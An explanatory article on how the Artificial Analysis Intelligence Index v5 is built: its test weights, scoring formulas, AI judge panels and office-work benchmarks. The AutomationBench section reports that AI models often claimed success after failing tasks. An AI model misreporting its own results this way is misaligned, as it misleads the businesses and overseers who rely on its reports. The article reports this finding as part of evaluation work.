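# Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5: how the score is built, its private tests and its first results

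## Artificial Analysis and its index before version 5

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index scores AI language models from 0 to 100 on their performance across a set of tests. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis released version 5 on 27 October 2026. Tests with withheld questions or answers make up 60% of the new score, which also relies more than the previous version on tasks that a model must complete from start to finish. At release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (57) and GPT-6.1 Sol (55). The best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) trailed the leader by 12 points, compared with 3 under the previous version. Even the 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, though its developer had not yet released the weights.

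### The company

Artificial Analysis grew out of an AI assistant for legal research that Micah Hill-Smith, a former McKinsey consultant who had studied law and computer science, was building in 2023. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview with both founders, he recalled having to work out which model was just good enough for each stage of the program, and at what speed and price. Hardly anyone was measuring those things independently. According to *Micah Hill-Smith*, a speaker page from the conference organiser AI Engineer, his first comparison dashboards date from early 2023. He and George Cameron, whom he had met during an internship at Google, launched a public site in January 2024 while both still had other work. They paid for the testing themselves, and Hill-Smith says it cost hundreds of dollars early on.

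By the time of the interview, the company had just over 20 employees. It publishes its rankings for free and earns its income from subscriptions and private testing. In its profile, *The benchmark of AI*, the company says it has benchmarked more than 500 models and that the organisations publicly citing its work include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Bloomberg, The Economist and the US Federal Reserve. The backers listed in the profile include the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross and the podcast's interviewer, Shawn Wang, so the interview is a friendly source. In its job advertisements, the company claims "many thousands of daily users".

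### Why a single number

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the results. Developers run benchmarks on their own models and publish the scores in launch announcements. The founders concluded early on that they could not simply collect those scores, because each laboratory prompted its models differently. When models are only a few points apart, such differences can change which one appears to be ahead. In the Latent Space interview, Hill-Smith said that Google gave Gemini 1.0 Ultra 32 worked examples in every topic to report a better result than OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

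Artificial Analysis therefore runs the tests itself, under the same conditions for every model, and combines the results of several benchmarks into an index, using a weighted average. Hill-Smith called it the "best single number to look at for how smart the models are", but added that it does not tell the whole story. In its published methodology, the company claims that its own index is a more useful synthesis than any other existing metric. The index mainly tests English text, and the company measures speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately.

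A note that the software developer Simon Willison posted on his weblog on 17 August 2026 shows how such a number is useful. Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, had just scored 52. This matched the score of GPT-5.6 Luna, a proprietary model, which customers can use only through its developer's service or its partners'. It was also one point below the scores of two far larger open-weight models, GLM-5.2 with 753 billion parameters and DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.7 trillion. The common score let Willison make the comparison in one sentence. Without it, he would have had to find tests that all four developers had reported and check that they had run them in the same way.

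Researchers use the index more cautiously. Sebastian Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of model architectures, prints the score on each model's card as a broad check on the release. He warns that a difference between two scores cannot show which design choice caused it, because training data, tool use and the amount of reasoning all affect the result. The technology news site VentureBeat suggested that companies with a particular use in mind look at the scores for separate categories of work as well as the total.

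### From exam questions to office work

Most benchmarks have a short useful life, usually because they saturate, meaning that all the leading models score close to the maximum and the test no longer separates them. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that almost any new model would now saturate the first version of the index, which the company once called the Quality Index. That version tested, among other skills, writing short Python functions, which he described as trivial for current models.

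Contamination can spoil a test well before that. Published questions may end up in models' training data, and a high score may then reflect memorized answers. Questions about plain facts are especially vulnerable, so Artificial Analysis published only a tenth of the questions in AA-Omniscience, its own test of factual knowledge.

Finding replacements is hard. Nathan Lambert (2026) wrote in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the field has much clearer methods for raising scores than for creating meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. The table is based on Artificial Analysis's version history and release announcements, and omits weight changes and minor patches.

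| Version | In use from | Tests added | Tests removed | Top score at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 5 August 2025 | IFBench (following exact instructions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500, AIME 2024 | – |
| 2.2 | 6 August 2025 | AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | – | – |
| 3.0 | 2 September 2025 | Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line work), τ²-Bench Telecom (customer support) | – | 73 (later in its run) |
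| 4.0 | January 2026 | GDPval-AA (office work), AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge), CritPt (research physics) | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | 50 |
| 4.1 | 16 June 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking (customer support) | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | 60 |
| 4.2 | 4 September 2026 | AA-Briefcase (long office projects), GDP.pdf (long professional documents) | GPQA Diamond | – |
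| 4.3 | 7 September 2026 | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA (business software) | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | 53 |
| 5.0 | 27 October 2026 | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software), Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 (hard subset) | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt | 58 |

Version 3.0 began the shift to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools instead of giving one answer. The 44 tasks the company eventually kept from Terminal-Bench Hard include modernising a COBOL program, recovering a password and configuring a web server. A task counts as solved only if all its automatic checks pass. To attempt these tasks, the model needs a harness, which is software that relays its commands to the computer, returns the output and enforces limits on steps and time. In τ²-Bench Telecom, the model plays a support agent for a telephone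 company while a second language model plays the customer. The final state of the simulated service, such as whether the customer's mobile data works again, determines the outcome.

In January 2026, version 4.0 removed three tests that, as VentureBeat noted, AI companies had long cited in their marketing. MMLU-Pro has 12,000 graduate-level multiple-choice questions, AIME 2025 has the 30 problems of a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench draws on programming contests. The most prominent addition was GDPval-AA, in which models produce the kinds of documents, slides and spreadsheets that people in 44 occupations make at work. These files have no answer key, so the company used an AI judge, a language model that grades other models' work, to compare two submissions at a time with the models' identities hidden. CritPt, also new, consists of unpublished physics problems that more than 50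 physicists devised. The best model at the time solved 11.5% of them.

Artificial Analysis announced version 4.1 on 16 June 2026 as a shift towards agentic work. Agentic tests made up half of the total weight, including 20% for GDPval-AA. The company also began to publish a cost per task, so that readers could compare a model's score with the cost of obtaining it. It removed IFBench from the index as saturated. Five weeks earlier, Ai2 (2026), the research institute that built IFBench, had published an article explaining why Artificial Analysis used the test.

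Scores on the index can change even when the list of tests stays the same. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis released version 4.1.1, which updated one test and replaced the ageing AI models that graded answers on three others. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

Artificial Analysis released two versions in September. On 4 September it explained that it had held back changes to keep the index stable during a run of major model launches, but was now bringing forward parts of version 5 because frontier models were advancing so quickly. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, which the company now considered saturated. The test has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with doctorates get 65% of them right, while skilled non-experts get 34% even with access to the web. The changelog on the company's home page, *AI Model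 & API Providers Analysis*, dates version 4.3 to 7 September.

These two releases raised the private tests' share of the weight from about a fifth to 40% and then, as Artificial Analysis reported with version 4.3, to 45%. The agentic share fell from 50% in June to 40% in September, partly because GDP.pdf, which requires a single answer about a long document, entered the index with a weight of 10%. Version 5.0 raised the agentic share to 60%, or 70% counting the physics problems, which models now work on with a code-execution tool.

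Version 5.0, released in October, included revised editions of four of the ten tests in version 4.0: AA-Omniscience, CritPt, Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench. The other six were gone, including GDPval-AA, which was still the heaviest component in June. In November, Artificial Analysis regraded every model on CritPt v2 for version 5.0.1, after the test's developers had made its grading more robust. The company's page *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* now labels the index v5.0.2.

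### How a new version resets the scale

The top score under version 3 had reached 73. When version 4.0 appeared, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led with 50, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro with 48. Scores fell because Artificial Analysis had replaced tests on which the leading models scored near the maximum with tests on which they scored poorly, not because any model had become worse. For example, if CritPt replaced a test with a weight of 10%, a model that scored 90% on the old test and 11.5% on CritPt would lose almost 8 points from its index score.

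The effect is easier to isolate by comparing one model's scores under two versions. Claude Opus 5 ranked first with 63 points under version 4.1.1 on 6 August 2026. A month later, Artificial Analysis listed it at 51 under version 4.3. In the meantime, Artificial Analysis had removed GPQA Diamond from the index, and the new edition of Terminal-Bench was hard enough that Claude Opus 5 scored only 49% on it.

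Readers also can't convert old scores into new ones by subtracting 12. In Willison's August comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro had 53 points and GPT-5.6 Luna had 52, both at "max", the setting that lets a model reason longest. Under version 4.3, at the same setting, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36 and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 38, drops of 17 and 14 points that reversed their order. Both leads are small, so the reversal is weak evidence of which model is better, but it does show that a new selection of tests favours some models over others. Scores can also rise between versions, as when GPT-6 Astra at max went from 53 under version 4.3 to 57 under version 5.0.

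For this reason, Raschka stores each version's scores in separate fields and records a model without a version 5.0 total as "N/A", even if it had a score under version 4.3.2. On 2 November, six days after the release, 87 of the models in his gallery had a page on the Artificial Analysis site, and 15 of those had a version 5.0 score.

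## How nine test results become one score

Version 5 of the index is a weighted average of nine tests. Artificial Analysis groups the tests into four categories (Knowledge Work, Coding, Science and General), and each category makes up a quarter of the score. A test's weight is its share of the whole index. Weights differ within a category. For example, FrontierCode 2.0 counts 1.5 times as much as Terminal-Bench 4.0.

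The table follows the methodology for version 5.0.1. In the grading column, a rubric is a list of criteria for marking work, and an Elo rating is a number computed from pairwise comparisons.

| Category | Test | Weight | Tasks | Attempts per task | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work (25%) | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | 91 | 1 | Elo rating based on AI judges' rubric marks and comparisons |
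| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | 1 | Automatic checks; share of objectives met, or zero if the model breaks a rule |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | 5 | AI judge with a rubric; every criterion must pass |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | 3 | Automatic tests and AI judge with a rubric; one blocking failure means zero |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 3 | Automatic tests; all must pass |
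| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | 70 | 3 | Automatic tests; all must pass |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | 40 | 5 | Grading server run by the test's developers |
| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | 3,000 | 1 | AI judge compares the answer with a reference answer |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | AI judge compares the answer with a reference answer |

### The weighted average

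Artificial Analysis expresses every result as a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by its weight and adds up the products. Multiplying the sum by 100 gives the index:

Index = 100 × (0.15 × AA-Briefcase + 0.05 × AutomationBench-AA + 0.05 × GDP.pdf + 0.15 × FrontierCode + 0.10 × Terminal-Bench + 0.15 × Terminal-Bench-Science + 0.10 × CritPt + 0.10 × AA-Omniscience accuracy + 0.05 × AA-Omniscience non-hallucination + 0.10 × HLE-Diamond)

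The formula has ten terms because AA-Omniscience appears twice. An improvement of 10 percentage points on a test adds 1.5 index points if the test has a weight of 15%, and half a point if it has a weight of 5%.

The weights keep the largest tests from dominating the score. The nine tests contain 5,156 tasks, and 4,000 of those are short-answer questions in AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond. If every task counted equally, these two tests would determine 78% of the score instead of the 25% they determine under the actual weights.

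The drawback is that each task in a small test has a large effect on a model's score. A model gains a full index point by solving four more CritPt problems on all five attempts. The same gain requires 100 more correct answers on HLE-Diamond, or 300 more in the accuracy part of AA-Omniscience.

### Bringing unlike results to a common scale

Four of the tests use pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed:

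pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

Here p is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one, and k is the number of attempts across all tasks and repeats. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks with three attempts each, so k is 198. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads that test with 67.2%, according to Artificial Analysis. That equals 133 successes and adds 6.7 points to its index score.

Repeating tasks reduces the influence of luck. A model that solves a task on two attempts out of three earns two thirds of the credit, so pass@1 measures average success rather than reliability. For AA-AnalystAgent, a data analysis test outside the index, the company gives credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly all five times. The company reasons that an analyst's answers are useful only if nobody has to re-check them. The same argument would apply to much of the office work inside the index.

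AutomationBench-AA and FrontierCode 2.0 allow partial credit, which can raise a score considerably. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% on AutomationBench-AA but completed every objective without breaking a rule on only 41.6% of the tasks. If the index used the stricter measure, the model's index score would be 1.3 points lower.

GDP.pdf gives no partial credit. Its 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria in total, or about 13 each, and an answer that misses any of its task's criteria scores zero. When version 5 launched, the best scores Artificial Analysis listed were 33% on GDP.pdf and 78% on AutomationBench-AA. Each test has a weight of 5%, so those scores were worth 1.7 and 3.9 index points. The difference reflects the marking rules as well as the difficulty of the work.

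AA-Briefcase produces no percentage. AI judges compare two models' submissions for the same office project, and the company turns the rubric results into simulated head-to-head matches, so that everything ends up in one Elo rating. Such a rating has no natural zero or maximum. Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by assigning 1000 to GPT-5.5 at medium effort, and then converts each rating with this formula:

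AA-Briefcase result = clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000)

"Clamp" means anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest rating at launch, 1812. Subtracting 500 leaves 1312, and dividing by 2000 gives 0.656. At a weight of 15%, that adds 9.8 points to the index out of a possible 15. GPT-5.5 at medium effort gets 0.25, which adds just under 4 points.

The conversion spreads 15 index points over a range of 2,000 Elo points, so each index point corresponds to about 133 Elo. In September, Artificial Analysis called GPT-6 Astra's gain of about 85 Elo over GPT-5.6 Sol "substantial". Under the version 5 formula, a gain of that size adds only 0.6 index points. Halving the range would double this effect without changing the test's official weight. The company says a fixed range keeps the test's contribution stable and that it may adjust the parameters as models improve.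 It does not explain why the range runs from 500 to 2500.

Elo ratings can shift whenever new models join the comparisons. To keep older totals from changing with every release, Artificial Analysis freezes the rating it uses in a model's total when it adds that model to the index. The rating on the model's own page can still change afterwards, so Raschka warns readers not to reconstruct the official total from the published test results.

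For AA-Omniscience, the index separately rewards knowing an answer and declining when the model does not know. Accuracy is the share of all 3,000 questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. The index uses 1 minus this rate.

Suppose a model answers 1,500 questions correctly, gets 900 wrong and declines 600. Its accuracy of 0.5 earns 5 index points. Its hallucination rate is 0.6, because it gave wrong answers to 900 of the 1,500 questions it didn't answer correctly. Subtracting that rate from 1 leaves 0.4, which earns another 2 points, for a total of 7. If it had declined all 1,500 of those questions, it would have earned 10 points. A model that declined every question would still earn 5 points.

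Part of the index score comes from converted ratings, partly completed work and wrong answers avoided, so a score of 58 does not mean that a model solved 58% of the tasks.

Raschka's gallery shows how the last step works. On 2 November it listed Mistral Large 4 with 40.6 for Knowledge Work, 18.9 for Coding, 13.0 for Science and 31.7 for General. The average of these four scores is 26.05, and the official overall score was 26.0. The two figures usually agree closely, but the frozen Elo ratings and rounding can cause small differences.

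### The conditions of the test

Artificial Analysis gives every model the same kind of instructions and no worked examples. The tests are mainly English text, but models that accept images also receive the pictures in HLE-Diamond and images of the pages in GDP.pdf. A text-only model receives only the wording of the 272 HLE-Diamond questions that include a picture, but the company still grades it on all 1,000 questions. The 272 questions with pictures are worth up to 2.7 index points.

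Two settings differ between models that answer directly and reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Artificial Analysis sets temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to 0 for models that answer directly and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another value. Models that answer directly may produce up to 16,384 tokens, or word fragments, while reasoning models may produce as many as their developer allows.

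These exceptions conflict somewhat with the company's stated principle of identical conditions. There is a case for following the developers' own settings, because a uniform limit would cut some models off mid-reasoning, but it means that models are tested under different limits.

If a request to a model fails for technical reasons, Artificial Analysis repeats it up to 30 times. It does not retry wrong answers. Staff review any requests that still fail, and the company does not publish results affected by persistent failures. A proprietary model can lose credit if every service that offers it blocks a question, but the company considers the effect immaterial.

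On each agentic test, all models also work in the same harness. Artificial Analysis uses Stirrup, its own open-source harness, for AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode and CritPt, and mini-swe-agent for both Terminal-Bench tests. Limits on run length range from 50 turns on AutomationBench-AA and CritPt to 1,000 steps on Terminal-Bench-Science. A model may well perform differently in its developer's own coding product, where the harness is built around that model.

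Tests that use AI judges make up 60% of the index. AA-Briefcase, which accounts for 15%, uses panels that combine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Only OpenAI models judge the other 45%. GPT-6 Luna applies the rubric in FrontierCode, and GPT-5.6 Luna grades GDP.pdf, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted GPT-5.6 Luna in August for several short-answer tests because it agreed closely with human judgment. A judge has little room for favouritism when it only compares an answer with a reference answer, but more when it marks code against a rubric.

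### What changed from version 4.3

The next table sets the weights of version 5.0 beside those of version 4.3. Its last column shows which tests count as agentic.

| Test | Version 4.3 | Version 5.0 | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 5% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 10% | Yes |
| GDPval-AA | 10% | – | Yes |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | – | 15% | Yes |
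| Terminal-Bench-Science | – | 15% | Yes |
| CritPt (v2 hard subset in 5.0) | 10% | 10% | Only in 5.0, on a broad definition |
| AA-Omniscience (v1.1 in 5.0) | 15% | 15% | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Diamond in 5.0) | 10% | 10% | No |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 5% | No |
| SciCode | 10% | – | No |
| AA-LCR | 5% | – | No |

Two new tests, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, make up 30% of the index's weight. To make room for them, Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR and halved the weight of GDP.pdf. Another 35% of the weight stayed with general knowledge, academic questions and research physics but moved to revised editions of those tests. The remaining 35% stayed with the same tests.

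Each removal slightly narrowed the range of skills the index measures. GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis still runs as a separate test, had 220 office tasks and let models search the web, whereas AA-Briefcase gives them a computer without internet access. SciCode asked for Python code to solve laboratory problems from 16 scientific disciplines. AA-LCR tested reasoning over sets of documents about 100,000 tokens long. Removing it and halving the weight of GDP.pdf cut the weight on answering questions about long documents in a single response from 15% to 5%.

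The five agentic tests in version 5 have a combined weight of 60%, compared with 40% for the agentic tests in version 4.3. Both totals are sums of the individual test weights, as Artificial Analysis gives no agentic share for version 5. In the weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) listed in June, the agentic half consisted of GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (16%) and τ³-Banking (14%).

Version 5 is 70% agentic only if CritPt counts as an agentic test. In version 4.3, a model reasoned to an answer and then put it in the required format. In version 5, it can run Python code in an offline sandbox for up to 50 turns before submitting. A broad definition of agentic work includes this, because the model can use a tool over many steps. But the task is still a physics problem with a definite answer, and a model may use the code mainly as a calculator. The lower figure is therefore safer for comparisons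 with earlier versions.

### The reasons for the weights

With version 4.3, Artificial Analysis named three aims for its recent changes: tasks closer to real-world problem solving, more private tests to prevent gaming, and less saturation. Some version 5 revisions serve these aims. The company removed saturated and published questions from AA-Omniscience. It also dropped 30 of the 70 CritPt problems because seven frontier models had solved them on every attempt. Even a model that scored perfectly on AA-Omniscience and matched the best launch result on every other test would have reached only about 67 points on the index.

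Artificial Analysis has not explained why it removed GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR, or why it halved the weight of GDP.pdf. All four tests are public, so its preference for private tests is a plausible motive. That can't be the whole explanation, because it also added Terminal-Bench-Science, whose tasks are public, at 15% of the score. The company may have removed GDPval-AA partly because it overlaps with AA-Briefcase, which also has AI judges compare finished office documents.

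Artificial Analysis also gives no reason for weighting the four categories equally. Version 4.0 used equal weights in January. By June the company had moved to 34% for agents, 24% each for coding and scientific reasoning, and 18% for general tests. In September it changed to 30% each for agents and general tests and 20% each for coding and science, and in October it returned to equal weights. Equal weights are easy to understand, but choosing them is still a judgment about which abilities matter.

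Artificial Analysis weights the same tests differently for other purposes. In its Engineering Index, engineering knowledge from AA-Omniscience counts for 30%, HLE-Diamond for 20% and the two science tests for another 20%. The two coding tests together count for only 15%, compared with 25% in the main index.

The effect of the weights is clearest for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It leads Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67.2% but scored only 25.5% on FrontierCode 2.0, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews. FrontierCode counts for 15% of the index and Terminal-Bench for 10%, so the two tests contribute 10.5 points to the model's score. With the weights swapped, they would contribute 12.6, and its total would rise from 46 to about 48.

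Claude Opus 5.5 would gain less from the same swap. It scored 46% on FrontierCode and at most 64.1% on Terminal-Bench, the score of third-placed GPT-6.2 Astra, so its total would rise by at most 0.9 points. Its lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro would shrink by at least a point, even though neither model's test results would change. The current weights favour a model that writes changes a software maintainer would accept over one that is good at varied work in a terminal. A company that needs server administration might reasonably prefer the reverse.

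A test also affects the index more than its official weight suggests when models' scores on it are far apart. FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science each count for 15% of the index. Claude Opus 5.5 leads DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 18 percentage points on FrontierCode, which adds 2.7 points to its lead in the index. On Terminal-Bench-Science it leads by 46 percentage points (59% to 13%), which adds 6.9 points.

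## Tests of office work

The Knowledge Work category has three tests. In AA-Briefcase, a model prepares the reports, spreadsheets and presentations for a business project. In AutomationBench-AA, it updates records and sends messages across a company's software. In GDP.pdf, it answers a question about a long document.

### AA-Briefcase

Artificial Analysis itself built AA-Briefcase, the heaviest of the three tests. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes four simulated projects, in data science, product management, banking operations and strategy for heavy industry. Specialists from companies including Google, McKinsey & Company and Boston Consulting Group developed the tasks over several months. Each project lasts several weeks, with two to five tasks a week, and the four projects have 91 tasks in all. The models must search nearly 2,000 source files, which include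 more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. Some files contradict each other, and some contain requirements missing from the task description.

These projects are private, but Artificial Analysis has published a fifth one that does not count towards the score. It concerns due diligence, the checks that an investor makes before buying into a company. In the sample task, the model submits a market overview as a PDF and its LaTeX source file.

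According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the model receives descriptions of the project, the week and the task, and the exact names of the files it must produce. It can run commands and code in a sandbox, an isolated computer with no internet connection. Python, LibreOffice and other programs for handling data and documents are already installed. A model that accepts images can view the pages it has made. Nobody answers questions during the run, so the model notes its assumptions in a closing summary. It has up to 500 turns and may abandon a task it considers impossible.

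Although the projects span weeks, each task is a separate run, and the model does not see what it submitted earlier. Where a later task builds on an earlier one, Artificial Analysis can give every model the same reference files, so an early mistake can't ruin the rest of the project. But this means the test can't measure whether a model keeps its work consistent over several weeks. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 took about 24 minutes per task on average.

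The score combines three measures. The rubric pass rate is the share of yes-or-no criteria that a submission meets, such as using the correct evidence or reaching the right conclusion. For analytical quality, a judge compares two models' submissions for the same task and picks the one with deeper, better-supported analysis. For presentation, a judge picks the submission that looks more professional. Both comparisons can end in a tie.

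At launch, Claude Fable 5 had the highest pass rate but met every rubric criterion on only 3% of the tasks. No model scored above 50% on 31 of the 91 tasks. Stronger models passed about 55% of the criteria that depended on the task description alone, but about 40% of those that required five or more source files. Weaker models tended to miss relevant files or submit unusable work, while stronger ones more often overlooked a requirement.

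The models with the best presentation ratings also checked their own pages most often. Claude Fable 5 checked 21 times per task and Claude Opus 4.8 checked 12 times, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview checked about once in ten tasks. Checking probably helps, though these models differ in many other ways.

The rubric judges receive the submission but not the source files behind it, and they are told to accept a citation if it is present, specific and well-formed. An invented citation could therefore pass. The judges can use the criteria to catch a wrong conclusion, but they may miss a false statement that no criterion covers. Artificial Analysis is stricter in Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test outside the index, where it compares each document with its sources and gives no credit for work that contains a serious fabrication.

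### How judgments become an Elo rating

Artificial Analysis uses one panel of judges for the rubric and another for the comparisons. Effort settings are in brackets.

| Panel | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | GPT-5.5 (high) | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (high) |
| Analytical quality and presentation | Claude Opus 5 (high) | GPT-5.6 Sol (medium) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) |

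A single judge decides each criterion or comparison, so the panels do not vote. Artificial Analysis divides the work evenly among each panel's three judges. The same judge marks a given rubric criterion for every model.

A program decides the simulated matches built from the rubric results, so all three measures end up as records of wins and losses. The classic way to turn such a record into ratings is the Bradley-Terry model. On the usual Elo scale, if two models have ratings A and B, the probability that the first wins is:

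p = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

This formula treats every verdict as equally trustworthy. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) notes that it performs badly when some raters are less reliable than others. Version 1.1 of AA-Briefcase therefore uses an extension called Crowd-BT, which adds a reliability value η (eta) between 0 and 1:

Probability that the judge picks the first model = η × p + (1 − η) × (1 − p)

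A judge with an η of 1 follows the ratings exactly, and one with an η of 0.5 picks at random. Suppose one model is 100 Elo points stronger than another and so should win 64% of their matches. A judge with an η of 0.9 will pick it only 61% of the time. The plain formula would then give it a lead of just 79 points, whereas Crowd-BT would give the full 100. Allowing for judges' mistakes therefore spreads the ratings out. Artificial Analysis found that the change shifted the scores but largely preserved their order.

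Artificial Analysis estimates reliability from past AA-Briefcase judgments, separately for analytical quality and presentation. It does not correct the rubric matches for reliability because a program decides them, even though AI judges give the marks that the program uses.

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) argues that Crowd-BT suits AI judges poorly. Crowd-BT's reliability value describes a rater who sometimes gives the opposite of the right answer, as a careless or malicious worker might. AI judges rarely do this, but they differ in how well they can tell close submissions apart. The formula also has no term for who wrote a submission, so it can't remove a judge's preference for work from the judge's own developer.

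In early December, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still led the leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* page with a score of 1811 (1812 at launch) and a confidence interval of 1802 to 1821. Claude Opus 5.5 followed at 1796 (1786 to 1807). The intervals overlap, so the order of the two is uncertain. Counting each effort setting separately, Anthropic's models held ten of the top 15 places and OpenAI's held none.

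### AutomationBench-AA

Zapier, whose service connects business applications, created AutomationBench to test whether AI agents can carry out routine work across several applications. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026), the version in the index has 657 private tasks in finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support. The tasks run in simulations of 40 applications, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, and have nearly 12,000 automatic checks, about 18 per task.

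The model has two tools. One searches descriptions of the applications' programming interfaces and returns the five closest matches. The other sends a request to one of the interfaces. The model must work out which application holds the information and which request will change it.

A sample task on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* starts with a message that the company has just closed a deal with Meridian Corp. The model must mark the deal as won and notify the right team. The customer database contains three deals with similar names. The spreadsheets list an outdated exchange rate and an outdated customer category alongside the current ones. The newest rows give a rate of 1.30, which makes the €120,000 deal worth $156,000, and classify the customer as "Enterprise". The rule for choosing the team is in an email that the model has to find. The rule also requires notifying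 the support team if the customer has an urgent open case, and there is one under the customer's parent company.

Six checks decide the result. Artificial Analysis calls a check an objective if the model must make it true, and a guardrail if it is true at the start and must stay true. The three objectives are to mark the correct deal as won, to notify the executive team with the right details, and to notify the support team. The three guardrails forbid notices to three other teams. A model that fails to notify the support team but makes no other mistake earns two thirds of the credit. A model that completes all three objectives but also notifies the vice president for sales, as the outdated category would suggest, gets no credit.

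Zapier's own score is stricter, because a task counts only if every check passes. Shepard and Salimans (2026) justify this in *AutomationBench* by saying that businesses do not want partially completed workflows. Under Zapier's rule, the model that forgot the support team would also score zero.

Gemini 4 Argon led at the release of version 5 with 78%. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* page listed Gemini 4 Neon first with 79.3%. That model completed 94% of the objectives, so broken guardrails lowered its score by about 15 points and probably affected around one task in six. Some small models, such as Gemma 3 27B, broke no guardrails, probably because they changed very little in the software.

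Scores on this test have risen fast. In July, the best model scored 48.6% on Artificial Analysis' measure. On Zapier's stricter measure, the top score in April was 9.9%. By December, the best models' pass rates on that measure ranged from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations. Finance was the hardest area in July, when models completed about a third of its objectives. In December, the leading model passed 65% of the finance tasks outright, compared with 46% in support.

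What a model reports about its own work doesn't affect its score, so it earns no points for admitting that it failed a task, though a business would much rather be told. Shepard and Salimans found that models often claimed success after failing. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 72% of its failures and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%.

Automatic checks avoid biased judging, but most look for exact text, so a model can lose credit by paraphrasing a required phrase. AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google helped Zapier write the tasks, using patterns from customers' real workflows. To test whether the tasks were solvable, Zapier gave models hints about which requests to send, and even small models then scored around 80% to 100%. Staff reviewed only a sample of the tasks by hand, and Shepard and Salimans acknowledge the risk that some are unrealistic or impossible.

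### GDP.pdf

GDP.pdf comes from Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Its 100 tasks cover ten professional fields and use 4,592 pages of documents, including insurance policies, leases, medical reviews and floor plans. Garre, Ritchie and colleagues (*GDP.pdf*, 2026) asked professionals for questions from their own work and kept a question only if at least two leading models had failed it badly, for example by missing decisive evidence or making up a claim. Because of this selection, a score of 33% does not mean that a model fails two thirds of ordinary document work.

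Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* page includes a sample task about a medical review of Ehlers-Danlos syndromes, a group of inherited connective tissue disorders. The model must name the subtype linked to mutations in the TNXB gene and explain what distinguishes it. Gemini 3.5 Flash named the right subtype, described its symptoms and inheritance correctly, and met 10 of the 11 criteria. It failed the task because it listed a related genetic condition as a separate subtype.

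Such near misses explain much of why the scores are low. If a model had a 90% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would pass a task with 13 criteria only 25% of the time. At 95%, it would pass about half the time. Artificial Analysis separately publishes the average share of criteria met.

Garre and colleagues found that models usually failed on small details in the documents. One task was to name the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave. A footnote changes Mastercard's date, which takes the company off the list, but most models ignored the footnote. In another task, every model recommended a type of drill bit that is generally sensible, although the document advises against it for the metal in question.

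Artificial Analysis uses the same questions and criteria as Surge AI but runs the test differently:

| | Artificial Analysis | Surge AI |
|---|---|---|
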